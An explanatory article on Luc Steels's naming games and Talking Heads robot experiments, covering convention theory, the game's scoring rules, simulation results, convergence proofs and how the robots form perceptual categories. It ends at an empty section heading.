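# Naming Games and the Talking Heads Experiments: How Artificial Agents Come to Share Words and Categories

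## How can a group agree on words without a leader?

A naming game is a short exchange, repeated hundreds or thousands of times, in which two members of a group try to use the same word for the same thing. One names something, the other interprets the name, and each adjusts a private vocabulary based on the result. Then another pair plays. Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher in Brussels, introduced the game in the mid-1990s to study how a vocabulary could arise from nothing. Researchers have since run versions of it with simulated participants, robots, human volunteers and large language models. "Agent" here means any participant, whether program, robot or person, that relies only on its own memory. Groups have repeatedly settled on a common vocabulary that none of their members designed.

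A word works only if other people use it the same way, yet nobody assigns the words of a language, and no speaker knows the whole language. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels (2015) calls the table of words that a population favours the "group lexicon" and points out that no agent holds this table. The experimenter compiles it from every agent's memory.

Luck alone would hardly ever produce agreement. If twenty agents each chose between two candidate words by tossing a coin, all twenty would land on the same word about once in 524,000 attempts, and a shared vocabulary requires such agreement for every meaning. Nor could people have settled their first words at a meeting, because they would have needed a language to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that Bertrand Russell made fun of this idea in 1921, saying he could not picture a parliament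 of elders who had never spoken "agreeing to call a cow a cow and a wolf a wolf".

### Conventions that nobody agreed to

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that saying language rests on convention explains nothing, because conventions are agreements and the first words cannot have come from an agreement. David Lewis replied in *Convention* (1969) by defining convention in a way that does not require agreement.

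Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action and care mostly that their choices fit together. In David Hume's example, two people rowing a boat care little how fast they row, provided they row in rhythm, so each keeps adjusting to the other. Lewis counts the choice of a language as another coordination problem, because it matters fairly little which one you speak if your neighbours speak it too.

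The smallest version has two people, A and B, and two possible words for one object, say "wabo" and "lu". Each person picks a word, and both get 1 point if the words match and nothing if they differ. A's points come first in each cell.

| | B uses "wabo" | B uses "lu" |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses "wabo"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses "lu"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, meaning that neither person could do better by changing word alone. If A and B both use "wabo", whoever switches alone loses a point. The same is true of "lu", and agreeing on either word earns the same points.

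Lewis's full definition builds on this. Take a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention when, in every such situation:

1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that all but one already do;
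5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served too: everyone would prefer that all follow that one, if all but one did.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A later version of the definition allows occasional exceptions.

The fifth clause, which makes conventions arbitrary, separates a convention from something that would have happened anyway. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) turn a similar idea into a test for social norms. The test is to run the same group many times from similar starting conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes. Their example of a failure is the race among high-speed trading firms. Each firm reacts to the others, but every such market ends up chasing the fastest speed that technology allows. Sharecropping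 passes the test. In survey data from over 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

The common-knowledge condition is harder to reconcile with naming games. Steels's simulated agents hold no beliefs about each other. They store only words and a record of how well those words have worked, so under a strict reading of Lewis's definition their vocabularies are not conventions. But philosophers have also doubted that human conventions require common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tyler Burge's case of an isolated people who believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional, because its arbitrariness depends on the situation and not on the speakers' beliefs. Naming games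 give this view some support, since agents without such knowledge reach and keep behaviour that fits the payoff table.

Lewis's definition describes a convention that already exists. Once everyone says "wabo", the table shows why they keep saying it. Steels's simulations address how twenty agents, each starting with its own guess, come to agree on a word in the first place.

### Language games

The word "game" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used "language-game" for a simple piece of language together with the activity it belongs to. In *Wittgenstein on ‘Primitive’ Languages*, Harris quotes the best-known example, in which a builder and an assistant have only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word and the assistant brings that kind of stone. In this language, knowing what "slab" means is knowing what to do when someone calls it out.

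Steels borrowed the idea in a narrower, more mechanical sense. His language games are short scripted exchanges between a speaker and a hearer, with an outcome that they can check. He compares them to asking a friend for the salt at dinner. If she passes the salt, the game has succeeded. If she passes the salmon, it has failed, and you point and try again. Neither player can see what the other is thinking, and they succeed or fail together. Steels's agents start with no existing words to learn, unlike Wittgenstein's assistant, who has already learnt which stone goes with which call.

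The set-up also assumes cooperation. As Steels acknowledges, the agents have no reason to lie and no choice about whether to communicate. The experiments therefore study how a willing group finds common words, but do not address why its members became willing to cooperate.

Three terms recur in every version of the game. If a red square and a blue triangle hang on a board and the speaker wants the hearer to pick out the square, the *referent* is the physical square itself. The *meaning* is the category the speaker uses to pick it out, such as [red], which fits only the square. The *form* is the word the speaker utters, which could be "red", "rouge" or an invented word such as "wabo". Steels calls the chosen object the *topic* and the set of objects in view the *context*. Whether a meaning singles out the topic depends on the context. If the board also held a red triangle, [red] would no longer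 be enough to identify the square.

The agents tie words to categories because names for individual objects, though simpler, would be useless as soon as someone changed the board. But two categories can pick out the same object. In the first scene, [square] and [red] do, so a hearer who takes "wabo" to mean [square] instead of [red] will still point to the right thing, and neither player will notice the difference. Steels compares this to a colour-blind driver who stops at the red light because it is the top one, and shares the road without trouble with drivers who stop because it is red. How a hearer guesses at meanings under these conditions became the central problem of Steels's robot experiments.

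### Success and coherence

When agents invent words independently, duplicates are unavoidable. One agent coins "lu" for [red] when another already uses "bomida" for it. An agent that hears both terms now has two words for one meaning, which is *synonymy*. If a third agent has coined "lu" for [large], the same word has two meanings, which is *ambiguity*.

Researchers use two measures to track a group's progress toward a shared vocabulary. *Communicative success* is the share of recent games in which the hearer picked the right meaning or object. *Coherence* is the degree to which agents would choose the same word for the same meaning when speaking. Steels computes coherence by finding the share of agents that would choose the most popular word for each meaning, then averaging over all meanings.

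Success and coherence can differ, as Steels shows with "pavement" and "sidewalk". British speakers say "pavement" and Americans say "sidewalk", but they understand each other. If six Americans and four Britons talk about where to walk, every exchange succeeds, so success is 1.0. Coherence for that meaning is only 0.6, because six of the ten prefer "sidewalk", and it can stay there as long as everyone knows both words.

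Early in a simulation, agreement on a word tends to come before success with it, because a hearer who meets an unknown word fails that game but stores the word. Later, once every game succeeds, there are no failures to make agents change their words. In Steels's simulations coherence still rises slowly at that stage, because agents hear the more common word more often, which keeps strengthening it in their memories. Leftover synonyms give every agent more words to remember and newcomers more to learn.

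### Ants and positive feedback

Steels argues that a group comes to favour one word through self-organisation, in which local interactions produce order across the whole group without a plan. His most detailed comparison is with an ant trail.

An ant looking for food wanders more or less at random. If it finds some, it lays down a chemical, called a pheromone, as it walks back to the nest. Other ants drift towards the pheromone, so more of them find the food and lay more pheromone as they return, which attracts still more ants. Soon a dense column runs between nest and food, although no ant has a map and removing any one ant makes little difference. When the food runs out, the ants stop laying pheromone, what remains evaporates, and they go back to wandering.

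Words spread through the same kind of feedback loop. Each agent keeps a private score for how well each word has worked and says the one with the highest score. If a few more agents use "wabo" than "lu", a speaker who says "wabo" is slightly more likely to succeed. Success raises the word's score, so agents use it more, which improves the next speaker's chance of success with it. When a word succeeds, agents also lower the scores of competing words, which has roughly the same effect as evaporation. A small lead therefore grows until one word dominates.

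The comparison is imperfect. Any passing ant can detect a pheromone trail on the ground, but an agent's scores are stored in its own memory and affect others only when it speaks. Also, when there are two food sources, the nearer one usually wins because ants cover the shorter trail faster and reinforce it sooner. Neither "wabo" nor "lu" has such an advantage, so chance events early on determine which word wins. Steels's comparison with the economist Brian Arthur's work on markets fits this better, since customers in those markets choose an operating system largely because others already have it.

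### Where the categories come from

All this assumes that everyone already has the category [red] and lacks only a word for it. *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) sets out three explanations for why two people, or even two robots, might divide up what they see in the same way.

According to *nativism*, evolution has given everyone the same inborn categories, and a child learning to talk only has to attach labels to them. According to *empiricism*, each person learns the categories from the world. People arrive at similar categories because they share the same learning mechanisms and live in similar surroundings, and again language only adds the labels. Supporters of *culturalism* suspect that bodies, brains and surroundings don't fully determine people's categories. Several ways of dividing up the colours would work, and many cultures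 put blue and green into one category. On this view, people come to share one division by learning from conversation how others divide things up.

Each explanation has problems. Steels grants, in favour of nativism, that children seem to pick up categories quickly and that cultures show strong common tendencies in colour and space. But pilots and sailors learn to classify winds and clouds as adults, and it is hard to see how genes could have supplied those categories. Spatial categories also differ between languages. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, describe a table as uphill, downhill or across from a chair where an English speaker would say it is to the left or right.

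Steels made two objections to empiricism in the original 1999 text. The first, that learning systems needed many examples and careful tuning by an experimenter, is much weaker today. The second is still serious, because it is unclear why learners who each work alone from different examples should all end up with categories similar enough to talk with.

Culturalism has a circularity problem, which Steels traces back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Language can spread a category only if people can already communicate, but communication seems to need shared categories. Steels proposes that both start small. Agents form their own rough categories, some of which overlap enough between agents for a game to succeed, and each success strengthens both the word and the category.

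Only the third position holds that language changes the categories, and a simulation can test this. No one can raise children without language, but an experimenter can remove language from a group of artificial agents and compare the results. Steels's group favoured the third position from the start. The project's web page, VUB AI Lab's *How do words get their meanings?*, rejects both inborn meanings and step-by-step learning from examples, and holds that agents negotiate meanings through use. Steels and Belpaeme are more cautious. They ask which design works best for robots, expect all three influences to play a part there, and take no position on humans.

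### What each experiment removes

Steels's original naming game has no coordinator or ready-made vocabulary, but its agents all have the same categories, and after a failure the speaker transmits the intended meaning directly. Steels calls this help a scaffold. The Talking Heads experiment removes it, so camera-equipped robots have to form their own categories, and they find out only which object the speaker meant, not which category.

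The minimal naming game is again a pure simulation, but without the scores. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes agents that keep a list of words, pick one at random and, after a success, delete all the others. The group still reaches consensus, so scores are not essential. A limitation of this simple model is that it rules out ambiguity from the start, since every invented word is new to the whole population.

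In some colour simulations, researchers remove language altogether and compare the agents' categories with human ones. Work with humanoid robots drops the assumption that an agent can recognise an object it has seen before. In later work, neural networks replace many of the hand-written rules. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) examines whether conventions can evolve culturally among neural-network agents. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) keeps the image-processing part of the system fixed, to separate perception from agreement on words.

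Human volunteers bring their own strategies, so games with people need no programmed behaviour. When language models play, they start with a full human vocabulary and biases from their training rather than a blank slate. Anagnou and Salge describe simulations in which, once the population is large enough, those biases lead every run that reaches consensus to the same word.

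## Steels's original naming game

*A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995) describes one of Steels's earliest simulations of this kind, in which agents had to name one another. Steels put five agents on a grid, all facing north. They started with no words and had eleven things to talk about: the five agents and six spatial relations, such as [front], [behind] and [left]. One agent picked out another, sometimes by pointing first, and then named it or described where it stood. Its partner answered with a name or description of its own, and the first agent said yes or no.

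Each agent held one word per meaning. After using a word in five conversations, it checked how often the word had worked. The less often it had worked, the more likely the agent was to replace it with one it had just heard. After 200 conversations the group agreed on almost nothing. After 500, all five agents used "ti" as the name for one of them. Most of the vocabulary was in place after about 1,000 conversations, though the agents took 3,000 to settle on a word for the last meaning. Steels then added a sixth agent that knew no words. Within 300 conversations it had learnt most of them, and three of the six agents, including the new one, were using "re" as the new agent's name.

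The 1995 article credits its mechanism to an "earlier" paper, *Self-Organizing Vocabularies*, although Steels presented that paper at a conference in 1996 and it was published in 1997. In his Talking Heads book, Steels also names it as the first appearance of the naming game. The agents in that paper already recorded how well each word had done and preferred the most successful one. In the book's fuller version, a word's success also counts against its competitors.

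### The rules

All the agents start with the same meanings, such as [dark] and [large], and the same syllables. Each keeps a private table of the words it has met, with a score between 0 and 1 for every word-meaning pair. A game then runs as follows:

1. The program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker chooses a meaning and says its highest-scoring word for it. If it has no word, it may invent one by stringing random syllables together.
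3. The hearer looks up the word, takes the meaning with the highest score and sends that meaning back.
4. If the two meanings match, the game succeeds. If they differ, or the hearer does not know the word, the game fails and the speaker transmits the meaning it had in mind. A hearer that has never met the word may now store it.
5. Both agents adjust their scores.

The experimenter sets how often a speaker without a word invents one and how often a hearer stores a new one. Neither rate matters much, as long as both are above zero. The game still works when agents always invent and always store.

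Scores change in steps of 0.1 and stay between 0 and 1. After a success, both agents raise the score of the word-meaning pair they used. The speaker also lowers the scores of its other words for that meaning, and the hearer lowers the scores of its other meanings for that word. Steels calls this lowering of competitors *lateral inhibition*, a term from neuroscience, where it describes nerve cells damping their neighbours. After a failure, each agent lowers only the score of the pair it used.

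Suppose the speaker and hearer have identical tables, and the speaker wants to express [dark]. The speaker's best word for [dark] is "pama", at 0.8. The hearer knows two meanings for "pama", [dark] at 0.8 and [large] at 0.5, so it picks [dark] and the game succeeds.

| Pair | Before | Speaker after | Hearer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pama" for [dark] | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "coba" for [dark] | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
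| "zapo" for [dark] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "bila" for [dark] | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| "pama" for [large] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "wabidu" for [large] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "limiri" for [large] | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The speaker has weakened three synonyms, and the hearer has weakened an ambiguity. Since every agent plays both roles, each weakens both kinds of competitor over time. Steels also describes a stronger version in which the speaker and hearer each weaken both kinds within a single game, which requires more processing.

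If the hearer had scored "pama" higher for [large] than for [dark], it would have answered [large] and the game would have failed. The speaker would then have lowered its score for "pama" with [dark] to 0.7, and the hearer would have lowered its score for "pama" with [large] by 0.1.

### From no words to a shared vocabulary

Steels prints part of the log of a small run with five agents and five meanings. The first game failed because agent 5 had no word for [light] and did not invent one. Speakers in this run invented a missing word only a tenth of the time. In game 29 agent 4 coined "di" for [small], and in game 32 agent 5 coined "pida" for [large]. Both games failed, but each hearer stored the new word. The first success came in game 43, when agent 5 said "pida" to agent 3, which had learnt the word in game 32.

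After 50 games, two of the five agents preferred "pida" for [large] and three preferred "gi" for [light], while [dark] and [red] still had no names. From about game 180, every game succeeded. By game 250, all five agents preferred the same word for each meaning. After that the vocabulary could not change, because the agents would say and hear only those words. The other words stayed in memory unused. Steels suggests that agents could forget them, but had not tried it.

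Twenty agents with twenty meanings passed 95% success after about 5,000 games and reached total success near 10,000. Steels divides 5,000 games by twenty agents to get 250 games each, or roughly ten per meaning. But every game has two players, so each agent took part in about 500 games, or 25 per meaning, which is still modest for a group that started with no words.

The agents agreed on some words sooner than others. After 3,000 games, coherence was 0.835. All twenty agents preferred "dato" for [dark], but only eleven preferred "gubo" for [yellow]. Steels also noticed that the success curve looked more like an S in larger groups, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off. Linguists have found the same curve when new expressions spread among real speakers.

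### New meanings, newcomers and replacements

A living language has to accommodate new things to talk about and speakers who are born and die. Steels tested these two kinds of change separately, each time letting twenty agents settle on words for twenty meanings before introducing the change.

| Disturbance | One per 1,000 games | One per 100 games | One per 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| New meanings | Vocabulary keeps up | Success plummets | Not reported |
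| New agents, with nobody leaving | Vocabulary unchanged | Success falls to about 70% and the vocabulary starts to break up | Vocabulary collapses |
| New agents, each replacing an old one | Vocabulary unchanged | Success dips but stays high; vocabulary unchanged | Not reported |

With twenty meanings, each comes up only about five times in 100 games, too few for a new word to reach twenty agents before the next new meaning arrives. Coherence fell more slowly than success in this test because agents kept their words for the old meanings. When Steels returned to one new meaning per 1,000 games, success recovered before coherence. The faster rate had produced many synonyms, and agents soon learnt to understand them all but took much longer to eliminate them.

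Newcomers disrupted the shared vocabulary more when no agents left. Steels's explanation is that new agents need enough opportunities to learn the existing words. A growing group seems to provide fewer because each agent plays less often. Each game has two players, so in the 100 games before the next newcomer arrives, each agent plays about ten times in a group of twenty but only about twice in a group of a hundred. According to Steels, a group whose vocabulary had collapsed could build a shared one again if newcomers arrived more slowly, though with different words.

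The replacement test matters most for human language, because vocabularies outlive their speakers. After 16,000 games, newcomers had replaced nine of the twenty agents, and the words were still the same. No agent inherited any words; newcomers learned them by playing the ordinary game. They sometimes coined their own, but these seldom survived, because hardly anyone understood them. Several earlier simulations of language origins had instead passed the vocabulary from parent to child in the genes. Steels thinks this may suit animal signals but not human words, which vary too much between peoples and change too fast. He expected that fast enough replacement would destroy the vocabulary too, but the run he reports did not replace agents that fast.

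### Three villages

In all these runs, any agent could meet any other. Steels also placed twenty agents in three clusters and made nearby agents more likely to play together. Each cluster settled on its own vocabulary, but some words became common to all. An agent in the leftmost cluster preferred "mugu" for one meaning, with a score of 0.95, but also knew the rightmost cluster's word, "ninu", with a score of 0.50. For another meaning, agents in both of these clusters preferred "mepabo", though each had a strong local alternative. Steels calls these common words an *interlingua*, a second language between the groups.

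After 4,000 games, Steels sharply increased contact between the clusters. Fewer games succeeded at first, but eventually all of them did. Agreement within each cluster fell slightly while agreement across the whole population rose, as agents gave up local words for global ones. The agents went through a bilingual stage, then a mixed one, and with continued contact moved towards a single vocabulary. A population can therefore hold several stable conventions for the same thing if its clusters seldom interact.

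### Five ingredients

Steels lists five features that he considers crucial:

1. **Room for several associations.** An agent must be able to store two words for one meaning and two meanings for one word. Otherwise it could not hold on to the competing options while the group is deciding.
2. **Scores.** An agent needs some record of which option has worked best. Steels reports that vocabularies do not converge when agents choose at random.
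3. **Invention.** Agents must be able to coin a word when they lack one. With a fixed list of words the group can get stuck in a poor arrangement, and it may have nothing left for new meanings.
4. **Lateral inhibition.** Raising the winner is not enough. Agents must also push its competitors down, or the competitors linger.
5. **Feedback after failure.** The hearer has to find out what the speaker meant, or it cannot learn the word.

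Steels writes that if any one of these mechanisms is missing, success does not rise, agreement stalls at a low level, or the number of words explodes. He infers from this that similar mechanisms must have been at work when human vocabularies emerged.

That inference is too strong, and Steels's earlier work is evidence against it. The agents in his 1995 article held one word per meaning and had no lateral inhibition, yet they built a nearly complete vocabulary. In another run from that article, ten agents with a fixed list of five words settled on one of them. The minimal naming game, which has no scores, is another counterexample. The five features may all be necessary within the book's design, where removing one leaves the others badly matched. That does not make them necessary for every group that has to agree on words, and human speakers could be using a different combination.

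### A proof that agreement must come

Simulations show that certain groups of agents reached agreement, but not why they did or whether other groups will. In *How to Reach Linguistic Consensus* (2006), Bart De Vylder, a doctoral student of Steels's, and Karl Tuyls proved that a population made up of one class of agents ends up with a common language. Earlier formal work had assumed that agents take infinitely many samples of each other's speech in every interval of time, whereas the agents in this proof need only a few.

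De Vylder (2007), in *The Evolution of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, restates the argument in general form for one meaning and a fixed set of competing words. He assumes that the population stays the same, that any two agents are equally likely to meet, and that only the hearer learns from a game. He also places two requirements on how the agents behave.

Agents must *sample*: on average, each word's share of an agent's memory must match its share of what the population says. An agent that remembers the last few words it heard does this. Agents must also *amplify*, or exaggerate the differences they have heard when they speak. The most common word must have a larger share of what an agent says than of what it heard, and so must the two most common words combined, the three most common, and so on. The agent must also keep the words in the same order and have no built-in favourites.

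In De Vylder's example, an agent remembers twelve words: C five times, B four times, D twice and A once. It squares each word's share of the twelve, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| | C | B | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share heard | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Running total | 0.417 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 1 |
| Share when speaking | 0.543 | 0.348 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| Running total | 0.543 | 0.891 | 0.978 | 1 |

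A small sample can mislead an agent, and one that happens to hear a rare word several times will amplify the wrong word. The key step in the proof is to show that, averaged over all the samples an agent might draw, its speech still exaggerates the differences in how often the population uses each word. The population therefore moves towards a single word from almost any starting point, except states such as an exact tie, which the slightest disturbance upsets.

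An agent that remembers recent words must remember at least three. The reason is easy to see with two words, if the agent says whichever is more common in its memory. Let *p* be the share of speakers who say "wabo". An agent that remembers one word repeats it, so it says "wabo" with probability *p*, and nothing has changed. With two words in memory, it has heard "wabo" twice with probability *p*² and once with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case it tosses a coin. The total is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p* again. With three in memory it says "wabo" if it has heard it at least twice:

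*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.648. Putting 0.648 back into the formula gives 0.716, and the lead keeps growing.

Agents can favour the most common word and still fail to agree. De Vylder tried a rule that raises the most common word's share but splits the rest equally among the other words, so that shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 become 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. In a simulation with 200 agents and three words, the words' shares fluctuated around one third each, because the rule kept reviving words that were dying out. Agents that only copy what they hear eventually agree, since words drop out by chance and cannot return, but they take far longer than agents that amplify the more common words.

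### Where scored agents can stall

The proof does not cover Steels's agents, which learn when they speak as well as when they listen. De Vylder examined scored agents of this kind separately and found a weakness that had not shown up in simulations.

An agent's preference for a word can strengthen even when the population is evenly split. Suppose only "wabo" and "lu" are left for some meaning, half the agents prefer each, and all understand both. In four typical games, an agent that prefers "wabo" speaks twice, hears "wabo" once and hears "lu" once. Under the stronger version of Steels's rule, in which hearers also lower the scores of synonyms, speaking twice raises the agent's score for "wabo" by 0.2 and lowers its score for "lu" by 0.2, and the two games as hearer cancel out. Under Steels's basic rule, "wabo" gains 0.3 and "lu" loses 0.1, so the preference also strengthens.

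A speaker learns little from success at this stage, because it finds out that the hearer knows "wabo" but not whether the hearer would have said it. De Vylder calculated that, with steps of 0.1, agents that updated as both speaker and hearer adapted to the speech around them about five times more slowly than agents that updated only as hearers. With steps of 0.05, they were about 26 times slower.

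Steels's groups of twenty came close to full agreement, so slow adaptation need not prevent it, but agents using other rules can fail to agree. In a related model that De Vylder co-published in 2005, speakers weakened synonyms only slightly and hearers did not weaken them at all. When he started 100 of these agents with two names for one object, they failed to settle on either in runs of 10,000 games. Agents with the same starting point escaped this deadlock under a rule in which only the hearer learns and weakens both synonyms and ambiguities, though De Vylder could not prove that they always would. His equations describe average behaviour, and he notes that extending them to a finite group of randomly paired agents had a rigorous proof only for two words.

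### What the hearer is told

All the book's naming-game simulations rely on telling the hearer what the speaker meant. In the log, the speaker merely "points to the topic" after a failure, but each object has a single meaning, the same for every agent, so the hearer knows what the speaker meant from seeing where it points. In a 2006 abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, De Beule, De Vylder and Belpaeme call this assumption "meaning transfer" and describe it as one of the field's major simplifications. They write that two agents "always exactly know what they are talking about", which is hardly ever true of real communication.

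The assumption also makes the problem easier in a way the success curves don't show. Because hearers always learn the right meaning, a word can become ambiguous only when two agents happen to coin the same string of syllables for different meanings. The hearer's half of lateral inhibition, which lowered "pama" for [large] in the worked example, therefore has very little effect here, but it becomes important once hearers have to guess at meanings.

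## How the Talking Heads robots formed categories and guessed meanings

In the Talking Heads experiment, hearers no longer receive the speaker's meaning after a failed game, and agents have to develop distinctions such as left and right before they can name them.

The robots were pairs of cameras on motorised mounts, about a metre apart and facing a white board. People stuck coloured rectangles, circles and triangles on the board and rearranged them. The agents were programs that took turns using the cameras. Steels first tested category formation and the full guessing game on computer-generated scenes, where speaker and hearer received identical images. He connected the cameras last. Most of his detailed examples come from the simulations, but an early game between two robots shows every stage from image to outcome.

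### From a camera image to numbers

In this game, Game 3 of its series, the speaker pointed its camera at two circles on the board, and the hearer pointed its camera at the same area. Each robot's software then split its image into segments. It merged neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, separately detected edges where the colour changed abruptly, combined the two results and ignored anything very small.

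Two robots facing the same board can detect different objects. In one game, the speaker chose a small rectangle that the hearer's software had discarded, so the hearer could not have picked it whatever the speaker said. The speaker had missed a yellow circle because reflected light made it blend into the white board.

Once it has its segments, the robot measures each one on several *channels*, such as horizontal position, height or redness. It rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values the channel can take:

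scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In an image 320 pixels wide, an object centred 200 pixels from the left edge scores 200/320, or 0.625. In Game 3, the speaker obtained these values for its two circles:

| Channel | Topic | Other circle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Vertical position | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
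| Width | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Area | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Redness | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Greenness | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Blueness | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The *saliency* of a channel is the distance between the topic and the nearest other object on that channel. With only two objects, it is the difference in the last column. Horizontal position stands out. The speaker ignores channels whose saliency is below a threshold set by the experimenter.

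The robot then rescales the values again so that the lowest in the scene becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The topic's horizontal position changes from 0.27 to 1, and the other circle's from 0.16 to 0. Both circles lie in the left half of the image, so without this step both would count as "left". The topic now counts as "right", meaning to the right of the other circle. "Large" and "small" also become relative to whatever else is on the board. Steels does not rescale colour this way, because he found that the agents categorised it better from the original values.

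The robot has to measure saliency before it rescales values to the scene, because rescaling would stretch even the tiny difference in width to the full range from 0 to 1.

### From a category to a word and back

The rest of the guessing game runs as follows:

1. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in the context.
2. It says its highest-scoring word for such a category, or may invent one if it has none.
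3. The hearer looks up the word, checks which of its meanings singles out one object in its own image, and points to that object.
4. If the object is the topic, the game succeeds. If not, or if the hearer is stumped, the speaker points to the topic.
5. Both agents adjust their word scores much as in the naming game. A hearer that didn't know the word finds a category that would have singled out the topic, and stores the word with that meaning.

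The third step lets the hearer use the scene to interpret an ambiguous word. If a word can mean [large] or [dark], and only one object is large while several are dark, the hearer takes the word to mean [large].

The robots have no arms, so they point by turning the camera towards an object and zooming in. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues explain in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that the pointing robot transmits the direction of its gaze to its partner. Words also pass between the agents without error. Pointing still has to be reasonably accurate, at least until a vocabulary exists. When a camera was knocked out of alignment, the wrong feedback destroyed vocabularies the agents had already built.

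In Game 3 the speaker chose the category [hpos 0.5–1.0], the right-hand half of the horizontal scale, and said "gofubo". The speaker had coined this word in an earlier game, but the hearer had been unable to store it then because it did not yet distinguish left from right. By Game 3 the hearer could make this distinction but still did not know the word, so the speaker pointed to the circle. The hearer looked for a category that singled out that circle, also arrived at [hpos 0.5–1.0], and stored "gofubo" with that meaning.

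### Discrimination trees

Steels used a *discrimination game* to study how an agent acquires a distinction like left and right. The agent plays alone. It picks one object in a scene as the topic and tries to find a category, or a combination of categories, that fits the topic and none of the other objects.

The agent keeps a *discrimination tree* for each channel. The first fork divides the channel into two halves, 0.0–0.5 and 0.5–1.0, and later forks halve those ranges again. On the area channel, [area 0.0–0.5] means roughly "small" and [area 0.0–0.25] "very small". Steels compares the process to pachinko, a Japanese arcade game in which balls drop through a series of gates. Suppose three objects have greyness values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the topic is the one at 0.6. The first fork separates 0.4 from the other two. The next fork, at 0.75, separates 0.6 from 0.9, so [gray 0.5–0.75] identifies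 the topic.

Sometimes an agent needs two channels. Game 24, from the simulations, involved four shapes, and the topic was the first triangle.

| Object | Height | Width | Fits [height 0.0–0.5] | Fits [width 0.5–1.0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (topic) | 0.170 | 0.513 | Yes | Yes |
| Second triangle | 0.653 | 0.570 | No | Yes |
| Square | 0.213 | 0.213 | Yes | No |
| Rectangle | 0.613 | 0.310 | No | No |

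Two objects are short and two are wide, but only the topic is both, so the agent combined the two categories. Using either channel alone, it would have had to halve the range four times to separate the triangle from the object with the closest value. The topic's width is barely above the 0.5 boundary because this simulation did not rescale values to the scene. Rescaling would have raised the width to about 0.84.

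When several categories would work, *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Steels, 1998) has the agent prefer the fewest categories, then the broadest, then the ones it has used most. The last preference creates a feedback loop, because choosing a category once makes the agent more likely to choose it again.

After failing a discrimination game, an agent may add a fork to one of its trees, and frequent failure makes this more likely. In the Talking Heads, the agent divides a category that has recently applied to something, but it doesn't work out which fork would have solved the problem, so the new one may be useless. In an earlier version that Steels described in *Constructing and Sharing Perceptual Distinctions*, the agent picked a channel completely at random, and nothing ever removed a bad choice.

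The later agents also prune categories that they have seldom used or that have seldom worked, and they prune faster when they are doing well. New categories get a grace period. Steels calls this approach *selectionism* and compares it to the immune system, which generates many antibodies and multiplies the ones that match an invader.

One tree printed in the 1998 paper shows that an agent can use some categories far more often than others. The agent had used the two halves of one channel 713 and 733 times, but a category four halvings deep on another channel only three times. It had never used one broad category. A second agent that practised on the same objects developed a different set of trees.

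In the book's main test, a single agent played 500 discrimination games on random scenes of three to six shapes. Its success rate, averaged over 25 games at a time, rose to 100%. The agent did not prune any categories in this run, and it stopped adding new ones once it stopped failing.

Steels then tested whether a settled agent could adapt. He first gave a new agent scenes containing only rectangles of the same shade of grey. Two of its five channels were useless because their values never varied. One was greyness, and the other was the share of its bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it) that a shape fills, which is always 1 for a rectangle. After 500 games, the trees for height, width and area had many branches, while the trees for the other two channels had not developed. Steels then introduced circles and triangles, which fill about 79% and 50% of their boxes,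 and varied the shades. The agent started failing again, and both undeveloped trees began to grow. After another 500 games, its success was steady and it had more categories.

Steels says this process is fast because the agents look for a difference between one object and its neighbours, rather than comparing many red objects to find what they have in common. They can then apply the same distinction in any other scene. He denies that the categories are learnt, although the later summary by Steels and colleagues describes the method as learning decision trees.

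The design also makes the task easier by building in some agreement before any agent speaks. Steels chose the channels, and every boundary must fall at a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The agents only have to discover which parts of this grid they need, and two agents that both develop a category for "left" will draw the line in the same place. Steels and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and report that prototypes (categories built around a typical example), neural networks and trees with random boundaries can all tell objects apart, but lead to larger differences between agents and make a shared vocabulary harder to reach.

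### The "gavagai" problem

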